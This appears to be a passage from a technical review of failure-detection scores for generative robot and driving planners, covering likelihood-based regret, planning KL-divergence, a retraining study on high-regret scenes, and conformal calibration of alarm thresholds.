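*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, a 2019 follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, attributes the effect to a mismatch between where the density is highest and where samples usually fall. For a standard normal distribution in 12 dimensions (say, two coordinates at each of six steps), the density peaks at the centre, but samples typically lie about 3.5 units away, where the density is about 0.25% of the peak.

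Regret can be high for a generative planner even when nothing has gone wrong, because the planner samples its actions instead of always choosing the most likely one. In the 12-dimensional example, an ordinary sample has a ratio score of about 0.998. Real paths vary in fewer independent ways, so the effect should be weaker, but it appears even in a choice between two options. If a planner passes an obstacle on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%, every pass on the right has a regret of 0.2.

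The better-plan mass works well without a reward function. It is the total probability of all paths more likely than the executed one. If the planner's joint distribution is right, the scores of its own samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.95 flags about 5% of them in any context. The score only measures how unusual a path was, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the path was bad.

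### A different choice of units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a further problem remains even if the model is perfect. A density is probability per unit of something, so it changes when the units change. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a robot has to cross a 10 m hall, and its planner's density is 0.6 at a speed of 1 m/s and 0.3 at 2 m/s, so going slowly looks twice as likely. If an engineer describes the same plans by crossing time, the densities are 0.06 at 10 s and 0.12 at 5 s, and going fast looks twice as likely. Switching from speed to time changes the most likely action, and therefore the regret, even though the planner behaves the same way.

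Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can make any such distribution uniform, which would bring every regret to zero. They conclude that likelihood can identify anomalies only with extra assumptions about which coordinates matter, and that people should state those assumptions.

For a robot, the practical remedy is to compare the probabilities of meaningful events, such as "crosses before the pedestrian" and "waits". An event has the same probability in any coordinates. Using events also removes the need to choose a neighbourhood width and avoids most of the sampling problem, since every path in which the robot waits counts as waiting. Someone has to define the events, and too coarse a definition can group a near miss with a comfortable pass.

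### Likely actions and good actions

The strongest objection to using likelihood as a measure of quality doesn't depend on any of these technicalities. A generative planner learns what its demonstrators did, including their mistakes. In the LoCoBot training data, a robot whose goal was blocked headed there anyway 20% of the time. Given the rules behind that data, a perfect model that compared only destinations would produce these scores:

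| What the robot does | Hindsight probability | Generalized regret |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to a blocked goal, close to the person | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Goes to the backup when the goal is clear | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The score depends on how rare a mistake is among the demonstrations, not on how much damage it does. The robot in the bottom row may only have taken an unnecessary detour, yet it scores worse than a robot that headed for a person. Going to the blocked goal would have had zero regret if 60% of the demonstrations had gone there.

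Designers of recent robot models distinguish the likelihood a model assigns to an action from the quality of that action. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions), warns that a policy can assign high likelihood to plausible actions and still fail when its own actions lead to situations the demonstrations didn't cover. In *CLOVER* (2026), a driving planner, one network proposes paths and another estimates the driving quality of each. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) likewise judges candidate paths by displacement error or a driving score that covers collisions, comfort and progress.

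When a planner is trained on curated data, it is reasonable to assume that demonstrators usually behave sensibly, so rare actions are more often bad than common ones. This makes regret a fair way to choose runs for a person to review, but it is much weaker support for treating a particular regret value as the boundary of acceptable behaviour.

### People react to the robot

Bayes' rule can also turn a person's reaction into an excuse for the robot. Suppose a planner cuts in front of other cars 5% of the time. The driver behind brakes hard 90% of the time if the robot car cuts in and 2% of the time otherwise. Given that the driver braked hard, the probability that the robot car cut in is

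$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.70$$

Cutting in is now the most likely action in hindsight, so its regret is zero, although it is what forced the driver to brake.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) discusses this confusion for a model that forecasts several road users together. It distinguishes acausal conditioning, in which a forecast can use another vehicle's whole future path, from causal conditioning, in which a forecast can use only what that vehicle has done so far. Suppose a robot car is waiting behind another car. Cars in a queue usually move off together, so an acausal forecast that assumes the robot car moves will predict that the car in front moves too, and driving into it will look safe.

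On recorded data, acausal conditioning improved the accuracy score by 8.2% over forecasts with no conditioning, and causal conditioning improved it by 3.7%. Seff and colleagues attribute the larger improvement largely to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions.

The hindsight distribution is acausal by design, since it conditions on everything the person went on to do. Causal conditioning wouldn't solve this, because it would remove the hindsight that the score depends on. An evaluator can reduce the problem by conditioning only on behaviour the robot couldn't have caused, such as where a pedestrian was already heading, or by checking separately whether others braked hard or swerved.

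### Which planners can supply the probabilities

As of 2026, the difficulty of the calculation depends on how the planner produces its actions.

| Type of planner | How to get the probability of a path | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Multiply the probabilities of its tokens | Any single long path has a tiny probability |
| Diffusion or flow-matching | Integrate along the path from noise to action | Hundreds of network evaluations per path |
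| Other samplers, such as the VQ-VAE above | Estimate a density from samples | Depends on the bandwidth, neighbourhood and number of samples |
| Single-output regression | Not available | The planner has no distribution |

A token-based planner divides movement into a fixed vocabulary and picks one token at a time, as a language model picks words. MotionLM uses 169 tokens, each a small change in position, and chooses two per second for each road user. The probability of a set of paths is the product

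$$P(A_1, \dots, A_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(a_t^n \mid A_{<t})$$

where $a_t^n$ is the token for road user $n$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is everything chosen before. This is exact and quick. But an eight-second path has 16 tokens, and even if each has a probability of 0.5, the path has a probability of 0.000015. The difference between two such numbers is useless as a score. MotionLM already groups its samples into a few distinct outcomes for forecasting, and regret could use the probabilities of those groups.

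The denominator in Bayes' rule still has to be estimated by sampling, because there are far too many possible robot paths to sum over. An evaluator can fix the person's recorded tokens, sample the robot's, and average the probability of the person's tokens over the samples. The ratio score doesn't need this step because both paths have the same denominator.

Diffusion and flow-matching planners start from random noise and turn it into an action through a series of small steps. The steps follow a learned velocity field $v$, and the log-likelihood of the finished action $x_1$ is

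$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \text{div}\, v(x_t, t)\, dt$$

Here $x_0$ is the noise that leads to $x_1$, and the divergence $\text{div}\, v$ measures how quickly nearby points spread apart. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accurate result typically takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and that with ten or fewer it can be badly wrong. Robot planners often use only a few steps to save time, and *π_RL* (2025) reports that their likelihoods are inaccurate when calculated with so few.

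The amount of computation matters less for sorting logs afterwards than for a live monitor. Robot paths are also much smaller than images, so the divergence is faster to calculate. *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023) compresses the joint paths of several road users before applying diffusion, and reports that this makes exact log-probabilities efficient to compute. Ai and colleagues train a network to predict the accumulated divergence directly, which cuts the number of evaluations about a hundredfold, though they tested it on small images, not robots.

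Researchers who fine-tune robot policies with reinforcement learning have developed several substitutes for the likelihood of an action. Qwen-VLA and π_RL add noise during generation so that each step has a known normal distribution. *ALOE* (2026) uses the training loss in place of the likelihood. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does something similar, assuming that the loss on an action falls whenever its density rises. *Stochastic Self-Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gets closer to a true density, but the result depends on hidden random inputs and includes a random estimate of one term.

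Most of these methods measure how much more likely one action became after a training update, whereas regret compares two actions under the same planner. A substitute's error may be similar before and after an update but quite different for two actions, so success in fine-tuning doesn't show that the substitute works for regret.

Many of these models also output only the robot's actions and don't forecast what people will do. An evaluator can use them to compute how likely an action was given the camera images, but not how likely it was given what a person did next. The sensor study's approach, in which the evaluator corrects the planner's input and looks at what changes, is more promising for these models.

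### Comparing whole distributions

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, had already used that approach to grade object detectors. They run a learned planner twice, once with the objects that the detector reported and once with the objects that were really there. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far apart the two output distributions are:

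$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t} \sum_{x} P(x_t \mid o^*) \ln \frac{P(x_t \mid o^*)}{P(x_t \mid \hat o)}$$

where $x_t$ is the car's position at future time $t$, $o^*$ is the true set of objects and $\hat o$ the detected set. A perfect detector scores zero, and so does one whose mistakes don't affect the plan.

Suppose the planner would brake with probability 0.9 if it had the true scene, but the detector misses another car and the probability falls to 0.1. The PKL for this choice is 1.76. Generalized regret would be 0.8 if the planner's car drove on and zero if it happened to brake. PKL therefore measures how much an input error could have changed the behaviour, while regret depends on the action taken. PKL has no upper limit. If the probability of braking fell to 0.001, PKL would rise to 5.9, but the regret for driving on would still be 0.8.

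Philion and colleagues trained their planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. It divides the area around the car into squares 0.3 m wide and gives each square a probability at each future time, so no neighbourhood has to be chosen later. It also treats time steps as independent and assumes that other road users don't react. When PKL and a standard accuracy-based score disagreed about which detections were worse, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time.

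In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues then calculated PKL for every entry in a public detection contest, which shows how such a score varies between contexts. The results below are for Noah, a lidar-based detector, with accuracy measured as mean average precision (higher is better).

| Scenes | Detection accuracy | Median PKL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.65 |
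| Car standing still | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Car moving at 2–4 m/s | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Up to 10 objects | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 61–70 objects | 0.67 | 1.26 |
| Rain | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.25 |

PKL was more than eight times as high at low speed as at a standstill, although detection accuracy was almost the same. At night, accuracy fell sharply but PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because there were fewer objects, especially pedestrians, to complicate the driving. The variation may therefore be correct, since a missed object matters less on an empty road, but the data can't confirm this because nobody labelled which errors were harmful. Either way, a threshold set at the overall median would flag more than half of the moments at 2–4 m/s and fewer than half at a standstill.

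Later criticisms of PKL also apply to regret for generative planners. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes detection errors that greatly changed the planning cost but barely affected PKL, because comparing probabilities ignores the cost of each outcome. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL-based scores because they assume a reasonable amount of randomness in the planner or the data, which isn't always there.

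A planner that always returns the same plan for the same scene has no spread to compare. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) works out what happens if an evaluator adds some by smoothing each plan with a kernel of bandwidth $h$. With a normal kernel, PKL is then at most an average of

$$\frac{(x - x')^2}{2h^2} + \ln\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,h\right)$$

summed over time steps, where $x$ and $x'$ are the positions planned from the two versions of the scene. Apart from a constant, this is the squared distance between the plans, and halving the bandwidth makes the distance term four times as large.

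## Does the probability-based score find failures that other scores miss?

Generalized regret is worth calculating only if it helps engineers find failures they would otherwise miss. The main test so far is a simulated driving study by Nakamura and colleagues. They used a reward-based planner so they could calculate displacement error, canonical regret and generalized regret for the same scenes. They then retrained the predictor on the scenes with the highest generalized regret to see whether the robot car drove better.

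### The simulated drives

The robot car drove for 20 seconds in each of 96 scenes that started from situations in nuScenes. (Nakamura and colleagues' project page gives the number as 100.) The other drivers were simulated by BITS, which learned their behaviour from recordings and has them react to the robot car. The predictor was AgentFormer, a neural network that forecasts the paths of everyone in a scene together. This version also bases its forecast on the robot's candidate plan, so the planner can take into account how others would respond to that plan. The planner was the tree-based one described earlier, with its hand-tuned reward.

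For each of the three scores, the researchers treated the 20 highest-scoring scenes as failures. They also ran the *p*-quantile detector, which flagged all 96 scenes.

A list of the top 20 scenes differs from a threshold because it always contains 20 scenes, whether three drives went wrong or fifty. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that regret has no natural value at which failure begins, and that a badly chosen list length will include harmless scenes or leave out real failures. They argue that an engineer sorting logs only has to inspect the scenes with the highest regret to decide where to stop. This is a sensible way to collect training data, but it doesn't work for a monitor that has to make a decision about a single new drive.

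### Regret against displacement error

The displacement-error list shared seven of its 20 scenes (35%) with the regret lists. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from 96 scenes would share $20 \times 20 / 96 \approx 4.2$ on average, and they would share seven or more about 8% of the time. So in this sample, a large displacement error was a very weak predictor of high regret.

The scenes with large forecast errors often showed the robot car crossing an intersection or trying to merge into crowded traffic. These scenes appeared on the regret list only when the errors affected the robot car.

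A small overlap shows that two scores measure different things, but not which one is right. The best evidence for regret is that all 19 scenes on both regret lists contained a collision in at least one time step. The study doesn't give the same count for the displacement-error list, so we can't tell how much better regret did.

The study also doesn't compare regret with the obvious alternative of flagging every scene with a collision. That rule would have found all 19 scenes without any hindsight calculation. Regret should improve on it by ignoring crashes that no available plan could have avoided and by finding drives that lost time without hitting anything, but the study tests neither advantage. Some low-regret scenes did involve collisions, since the 17 that the researchers later held out for testing had an average collision cost of 0.411, but the study doesn't report whether those collisions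 were avoidable.

Unlike the *p*-quantile detector, regret can also flag a crash to which the predictor gave a fairly high probability, as long as a better plan was available. Nakamura and colleagues consider this an advantage of their score, and it is one for finding bad drives. But the forecast may have been accurate, in which case the planner chose too risky a plan and retraining the predictor won't help.

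Other groups' results support the claim that displacement error is a poor guide to failures. Tran and colleagues had already found that error on a fixed dataset doesn't track driving performance. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) tested a model that predicts the car's own path. They trained one version in the usual way, on recorded situations, and a second version also on situations that its own earlier forecasts had led to. When each version made a single six-second forecast on nuScenes, the two were practically identical, with minADE of 1.14 m and 1.15 m and collision rates of 2.97% and 2.96%. When the car replanned every half second, the collision rate was 3.95% for the first version and 3.08% for the second. The single-forecast minADE didn't reveal this difference, though the experiment wasn't a full test of interaction because other road users replayed their recorded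 paths.

The evidence against displacement error is therefore strong, but there is much weaker evidence that generalized regret identifies failures accurately, because nobody independently labelled the 96 scenes as failed or acceptable. Without those labels, generalized regret has no measured AUROC, false-alarm rate or miss rate, unlike the detector that Farid and colleagues tested on hand-labelled data.

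### Probability against reward

Canonical and generalized regret agreed on 95% of their top 20. In other words, 19 scenes were the same and one was different.

In the scene that ranked in the top 20 only under generalized regret, the robot car drove through stopped traffic at an intersection. In the scene that ranked there only under canonical regret, it drove a little too cautiously near stationary vehicles. Nakamura and colleagues call the first a safety-critical failure and the second merely inefficient, and they say the difference illustrates that converting rewards to probabilities makes decisions comparable across contexts.

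Most people would prefer the list with the dangerous scene on it. But the two lists differ by only one scene, and that may be because of where they end. If the two scenes ranked 20th and 21st on both lists, in opposite orders, then lists of 21 would contain the same scenes. The study doesn't report the ranks. The swap also replaces one possible failure with a worse one rather than removing a false alarm, because needless caution is a system-level failure under the researchers' definition if a wrong forecast caused it.

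The high agreement isn't surprising, because the two scores can disagree only when they compare different situations. The 96 scenes included intersections, merges and stopped traffic, but they all used one simulator and one set of reward weights, so the scale of the reward may not have varied enough to make the scores disagree much. The 19 shared scenes are reasonable evidence that canonical regret was already good enough here.

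Testing the claim properly would require setting a threshold for each score in one deployment context, applying it unchanged in another where rewards are larger or smaller, and comparing the failures each score flags with labels people had assigned beforehand. Until someone does this, the argument for using probability instead of reward rests mainly on the truck and intersection examples, and on generative planners having no reward to use.

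### Retraining on the worst scenes

If high-regret scenes are the ones where bad forecasts did damage, a predictor should learn more from them than from other scenes. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues set aside 20 of the 96 scenes, three with high regret and 17 with low regret. They made four training sets from the other 76: the lowest-regret scenes, a random selection, the highest-regret scenes, and all 76.

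They fine-tuned AgentFormer on each set, adjusting only the last 1.5 million of its 17.7 million parameters, and repeated this with three random seeds. Then they put each retrained predictor back into the car and ran the held-out scenes again. Collision cost is the car's total penalty for collisions. Collision severity is that cost divided by the number of frames in which the car was touching something, so it distinguishes a hard crash from a long scrape.

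| Fine-tuning data | ADE, high-regret scenes | Collision cost, high-regret scenes | Collision severity, high-regret scenes | Average regret, high-regret scenes | Collision cost, low-regret scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.829 | 0.848 | 0.034 | 0.411 |
| Lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.489 | 0.794 | 0.019 | 0.670 |
| Random | 0.366 | 7.209 | 0.743 | 0.016 | 0.495 |
| Highest regret | 0.333 | 3.763 | 0.588 | 0.016 | 0.397 |
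| All 76 scenes | 0.326 | 1.176 | 0.377 | 0.013 | 0.486 |

(The ADE column gives the best seed for each set. The others give averages over the three seeds.)

High-regret data reduced the collision cost on the high-regret scenes by 65%, against 33% for random data and 31% for low-regret data. The gap between high-regret and random data is large compared with the variation between seeds. A two-sample t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a *p*-value of about 0.01.

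That test only accounts for random variation in training, though, not for chance in which three scenes were included. An average cost of 10.829 over three scenes is a total of about 32, and a single bad crash could account for most of it. If so, the column mainly shows which predictors avoided that crash.

Part of the improvement over the original predictor is probably also a selection effect. The three scenes counted as high-regret because the original predictor had led to bad driving in them. The planner samples its candidate plans at random, so driving in those scenes would probably improve after almost any change to the system, or even on a second run. Even fine-tuning on the scenes that had gone best cut average regret in the three high-regret scenes from 0.034 to 0.019. Comparing the retrained predictors with each other avoids this problem, because none of them was used to choose the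 scenes.

Average regret, though, was 0.016 after training on either high-regret or random data, so selecting scenes by regret did no better than random selection at lowering regret. Part of the reason may be that regret hardly changes with severity once a mistake is large, so a milder crash lowers the collision cost but has little effect on regret. The tie is also a problem for anyone who wants to use generalized regret to check whether a fix worked.

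Results on the low-regret scenes changed little. Nakamura and colleagues write that high-regret data improved all three driving measures there too, but their table shows average regret unchanged at 0.006 and collision severity slightly up, from 0.051 to 0.062. The standard deviation of 0.814 reported for the collision cost of 0.397 is probably a misprint, because three non-negative costs with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.69.

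Prediction error fell with every training set, including the low-regret one. On the high-regret scenes, training on low-regret data reduced ADE about 80% as much as training on the full set. Most of that improvement must have come from adapting to how the simulator's drivers behave, which the predictor could learn from any of the scenes. The researchers offer a similar explanation for why high-regret data also improved forecasts in the low-regret scenes.

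The table also shows that displacement error is more informative on high-regret scenes, where ranking the five predictors by ADE gives the same order as ranking them by collision cost. On the low-regret scenes, the rank correlation is only 0.2. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that high-regret scenes are harder and more interactive, so better forecasts there improve the driving. Five predictors and three scenes are too few to establish this pattern, but it suggests that engineers could use regret to find the scenes where forecasts matter, and then use ordinary prediction error to compare predictors on those scenes.

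### Do the selected scenes rival the full set?

Fine-tuning on high-regret data used 23% of the deployment data and nearly matched fine-tuning on all of it in prediction error on the high-regret scenes (0.333 against 0.326). Nakamura and colleagues call it "competitive", which is fair for prediction error but not for collisions. The selected scenes achieved about 73% of the full set's reduction in collision cost, which is good for so little data, but left a collision cost more than three times as high. The same t-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for this difference, so the full set's lead over the selected scenes is nearly as clear as the selected scenes' lead over random ones.

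The full set contained the same high-regret scenes plus all the others. Unless training on the full set also took more steps, the extra improvement must have come from the low-regret scenes. These results suggest that low-regret scenes can still be useful, perhaps because they show how the simulated drivers normally behave, although an earlier version of the paper said that a predictor needn't waste capacity on harmless mistakes.

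The 23% figure is also hard to interpret precisely because the paper gives 20 scenes for each of the smaller training sets, while the project page by Nakamura and colleagues gives 17.

| Scenes used | Share of the 76 available | Share of all 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 26.3% | 20.8% |

Seventeen out of 76 comes closest. It would also make sense if "high-regret" meant the original top 20, because holding out three of those for testing leaves 17. A training set of 20 would need three scenes from outside the top 20. Either way, the selected set was about a quarter of the available scenes or a little less, so the discrepancy has little effect on the conclusions.

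Selecting drives by regret reduces training time but not data collection, because the robot has to complete every drive before the drives can be ranked. The overall reduction in work is therefore smaller than the percentage suggests. With 76 short scenes, it is trivial. It could be substantial for a fleet that records thousands of hours a week, but a small selected share might not do as well at that scale.

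The researchers didn't fine-tune on the scenes with the largest average displacement error (ADE), so the experiment doesn't show that selecting by regret beats selecting by ADE. They also didn't fine-tune on the scenes with the highest canonical regret, but 19 of those 20 scenes were also on the probability-based list, so the two training sets would have been almost the same. The retraining results therefore support regret in general but provide almost no evidence about the probability-based version.

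### Scoring scenes by their worst moment, and a loss that got in the way

An appendix to an earlier version of the paper varies how the method scores a scene, using either the average regret across time steps or the regret at the single worst step. It also varies the loss functions used in fine-tuning.

AgentFormer's original training included a collision loss, which discourages forecasts in which someone runs into the robot car's planned path, and a diversity loss, which encourages varied forecasts. Fine-tuning in the main experiments omitted both. All results below are from single runs on the three held-out high-regret scenes.

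| How scenes were ranked | Extra losses | Collision cost | Collision severity | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | None | 4.286 | 0.690 | 0.014 |
| Worst time step | None | 4.713 | 0.520 | 0.020 |
| Average regret | Diversity | 7.477 | 0.654 | 0.014 |
| Average regret | Collision and diversity | 14.505 | 0.960 | 0.048 |

The two ways of ranking scenes gave collision costs that differed by 0.43, which is less than half the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment and could easily be noise. Ranking by the worst step led to milder collisions, as one would hope from a score meant to catch brief disasters, but also to higher average regret. On the low-regret scenes, it raised the collision cost by 37%, while ranking by the average lowered it by 16%. With only one run of each, there's no good reason to prefer either.

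The loss functions mattered far more. With both original losses, fine-tuning on the high-regret scenes raised the collision cost to 14.505, compared with 10.829 without fine-tuning. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the robot car collides with someone in many of these scenes, so the collision loss penalises the predictor for correctly forecasting the collision.

This fits the failures found in the high-regret scenes. In several of them, the predictor forecast that stopped vehicles would start moving if the robot car drove towards them. A loss that discourages forecasts of collisions could well have taught it to predict that others will always get out of the way. This pattern may be the most useful finding from the score in the study, because it gave the engineers a specific fault to fix in the predictor's training.

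It also makes the effect of data selection harder to judge. With the same selected scenes, the collision cost ranged from about 4 to 14 depending on the losses, a wider range than the 3.4 gap between high-regret and random data. High-regret data with only the diversity loss added back scored 7.477, no better than the 7.209 for random data with neither loss. The appendix doesn't include random data with the original losses, so it doesn't show whether the collision loss harms fine-tuning in general or only on scenes with many collisions.

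### Replications and later work

Nakamura and colleagues presented the study at the 2024 Conference on Robot Learning, and the proceedings appeared in 2025. Title searches up to October 2026 found no replication by another group and no later study that applies generalized regret to a different planner or simulator, but these searches could miss a paper that uses another name for the score. The project page still listed the code as "soon" in September 2025, which would make an exact replication difficult.

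Yadav and colleagues also try to improve a predictor for closed-loop driving, but the "regret" in their title refers to a shortcut in training, not a failure score. A model takes this shortcut when it adjusts an earlier forecast to make the next situation easier to predict, so it never learns to recover from its mistakes. Their method blocks the shortcut and trains the model on the situations its own forecasts lead to, without first picking out the drives that went badly. At the fastest replanning rate they tested, it reduced collisions by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario (drone recordings of busy intersections) and 17% on Argoverse 2 (another driving dataset), averaged over five seeds.

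These percentages aren't comparable with the 65% from the regret study, which covers only three scenes, chosen because they had gone wrong. The two methods could be combined, since one changes how a predictor trains and the other changes which drives it trains on. Neither study tests whether choosing high-regret drives would still help a predictor that already learns from the consequences of its own forecasts.

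## How can a threshold be set to give a chosen false-alarm rate?

Nakamura and colleagues flagged the 20 highest-scoring of 96 scenes, choosing 20 because the dataset was small. This rule fixes the number of alarms but not the error rate. If only five of the 96 scenes were real failures, it flagged at least 15 of the 91 acceptable ones (16%). If 40 were failures, it missed at least half of them. Keeping the 20th-highest score as a fixed threshold for later runs wouldn't set the false-alarm rate either, because nobody knows what share of acceptable runs would exceed it.

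To control false alarms, engineers need scores from runs that people have judged acceptable. Split conformal calibration turns those scores into a threshold with a known limit on its average false-alarm rate. The limit holds for any score, even one that detects failures poorly.

### Split conformal calibration

1. Choose a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and settle every detail of how to calculate the score.
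2. Collect $n$ acceptable rollouts that played no part in training the predictor, the planner or the score.
3. Keep the highest score from each rollout, $S_i = \max_t s_{i,t}$, where $s_{i,t}$ is the score of rollout $i$ at time $t$.
4. Sort these $n$ numbers and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\gamma$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
5. Flag a new rollout if its score ever exceeds $\gamma$.

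With 99 acceptable rollouts and a 10% target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. With 19 rollouts and a 5% target, $k = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest score. With fewer than 19 rollouts and a 5% target, $k$ exceeds $n$, and the only threshold that meets the target is infinity, which never raises an alarm. The method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ rollouts, or 99 for a 1% target.

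"Split" refers to the second step. A model usually scores its own training runs as more normal than new ones, so a threshold set on training runs would be too low.

The third step makes the guarantee apply to whole rollouts. To monitor two-armed robots, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, smooth the scores over 50 time steps, giving the most recent ones the most weight, and keep the maximum. They point out that whole rollouts can still be exchangeable even though neighbouring time steps are correlated and so are not.

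Mislabeled calibration rollouts also affect the false-alarm rate. Suppose five of the 99 rollouts were unnoticed failures and had the five highest scores. The 90th-smallest score would then be the 90th of only 94 scores from acceptable rollouts, and the false-alarm rate would fall from 10% to about 5%. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the higher threshold misses more failures.

### Why the bound holds

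Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of a new acceptable rollout. If it is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, it is equally likely to take any position when all $n+1$ scores are sorted. (Assume for now that no two are equal.) It exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score only if its position is $k+1$ or higher. There are $n+1-k$ such positions, so

$$P(S_{n+1} > \gamma) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} = 1 - \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

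The last step holds because $k \ge (n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ties can only lower the probability, since a score equal to the threshold doesn't trigger an alarm. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so their distribution can have any shape.

In both examples above, the probability equals the target exactly, at 10/100 and 1/20.

The $n+1$ in the formula accounts for the new rollout. With 20 calibration rollouts and a 5% target, the 95th percentile is the 19th-smallest score, which would give a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The correct threshold is the largest score, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%.

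Some published monitors omit this correction. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) leaves it out and describes its error level as approximate for that reason. Ward and colleagues describe their error level as guaranteed, although they use the uncorrected quantile and average the thresholds from 32 random splits of the data. The proof above doesn't cover an average of thresholds. With a few hundred rollouts, the practical difference is probably small.

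### A 5% guarantee can come with a 10% rate

The probability in the proof is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the next rollout. But an engineer calibrates only once, and the resulting threshold can have a false-alarm rate well above the target over all future acceptable rollouts.

The calculation is easy for 19 rollouts and a 5% target, assuming that scores are continuous and rollouts are independent. Let $c$ be the score that exactly 10% of acceptable rollouts exceed. The real false-alarm rate is above 10% only if the threshold is below $c$. Since the threshold is the largest calibration score, all 19 scores would have to be below $c$, which happens with probability

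$$0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$$

About one calibration set in seven gives a threshold with at least twice the intended false-alarm rate. The rate is above 5% for $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, of calibration sets. The average is still 5%, because the other sets give lower rates.

More rollouts reduce the variation. These are the figures for a 5% target:

| Acceptable rollouts | Threshold | Chance that the real rate is above 10% |
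|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest score | 13.5% |
| 99 | 95th-smallest score | 2.5% |
| 199 | 190th-smallest score | 0.4% |

An engineer can also ask for a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the real false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With the largest score as the threshold, this requires $0.95^n \le 0.05$, or 59 rollouts instead of 19. The threshold is then higher, so the false-alarm rate averages only 1.7% and the detector probably misses more failures.

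How much this matters depends on who relies on the threshold. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about missed warnings. A single driver will probably face very few dangerous situations, so the average guarantee is close to what that driver cares about. But if a company installs the same threshold in a thousand cars and it happens to be too high or too low, all of them are affected.

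### Thresholds that change over time

Some scores rise and fall during a normal run. Suppose a robot's score is typically 0.2 while it approaches a crowd and 0.6 while it merges, and acceptable runs sometimes reach 0.9 during the merge. A constant threshold has to be near 0.9 to keep false alarms rare, so a score of 0.5 during the approach raises no alarm, even if no acceptable run has come close to 0.5 at that stage.

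A functional conformal band gives each time step its own threshold. The engineer first uses some acceptable rollouts to estimate the usual score $m_t$ and its usual spread $w_t$ at each time $t$. For each of the $n$ remaining rollouts, the engineer then records the largest deviation,

$$D_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - m_t}{w_t}$$

and takes the $k$-th smallest of these as $q$, with the same $k$ as before. The threshold at time $t$ is $m_t + q\,w_t$. If the spread is 0.05 during the approach and 0.1 during the merge, and $q$ is 3, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.9, and the band catches the 0.5.

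The same proof applies to the whole band because $D_i$ is still one number per rollout. A new acceptable rollout stays under the band at every time step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Calibrating each time step separately would not guarantee this, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm.

Rolland and colleagues report that their monitor flags 0.2–3% of acceptable time steps with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and 10–15% with $\alpha$ at 0.99. They present this as a mismatch between the nominal and actual levels, but $\alpha$ applies to whole rollouts, so these figures don't show whether the level was right. A monitor could flag 10% of all time steps and still flag nearly every rollout at least once. Their main results after calibration average over values of $\alpha$ from 0.80 to 0.95, at which most acceptable rollouts should set off at least one alarm.

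A band works best when every run follows the same schedule, as in a factory task. Robots that move among people seldom follow a fixed schedule. If the crowd is closer than usual and the robot merges five seconds early, a normal merging score of 0.6 exceeds the approach threshold of 0.35 and sets off a false alarm. A constant threshold of 0.9 does not depend on timing. It also requires no separate decision about the threshold after most of the calibration runs have ended, and it leaves all the acceptable rollouts available for calibration. The constant threshold is the safer choice when timing varies or data is scarce. An engineer could also tie the band to the stage of the task instead of the clock, if the robot can identify the stage reliably.

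### Limiting misses needs failed rollouts

Setting the threshold this way does not limit the miss rate, because the calculation uses no failed rollouts. For example, if the failure score were a random number, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 5% of acceptable rollouts but also only 5% of failed ones, missing the other 95%.

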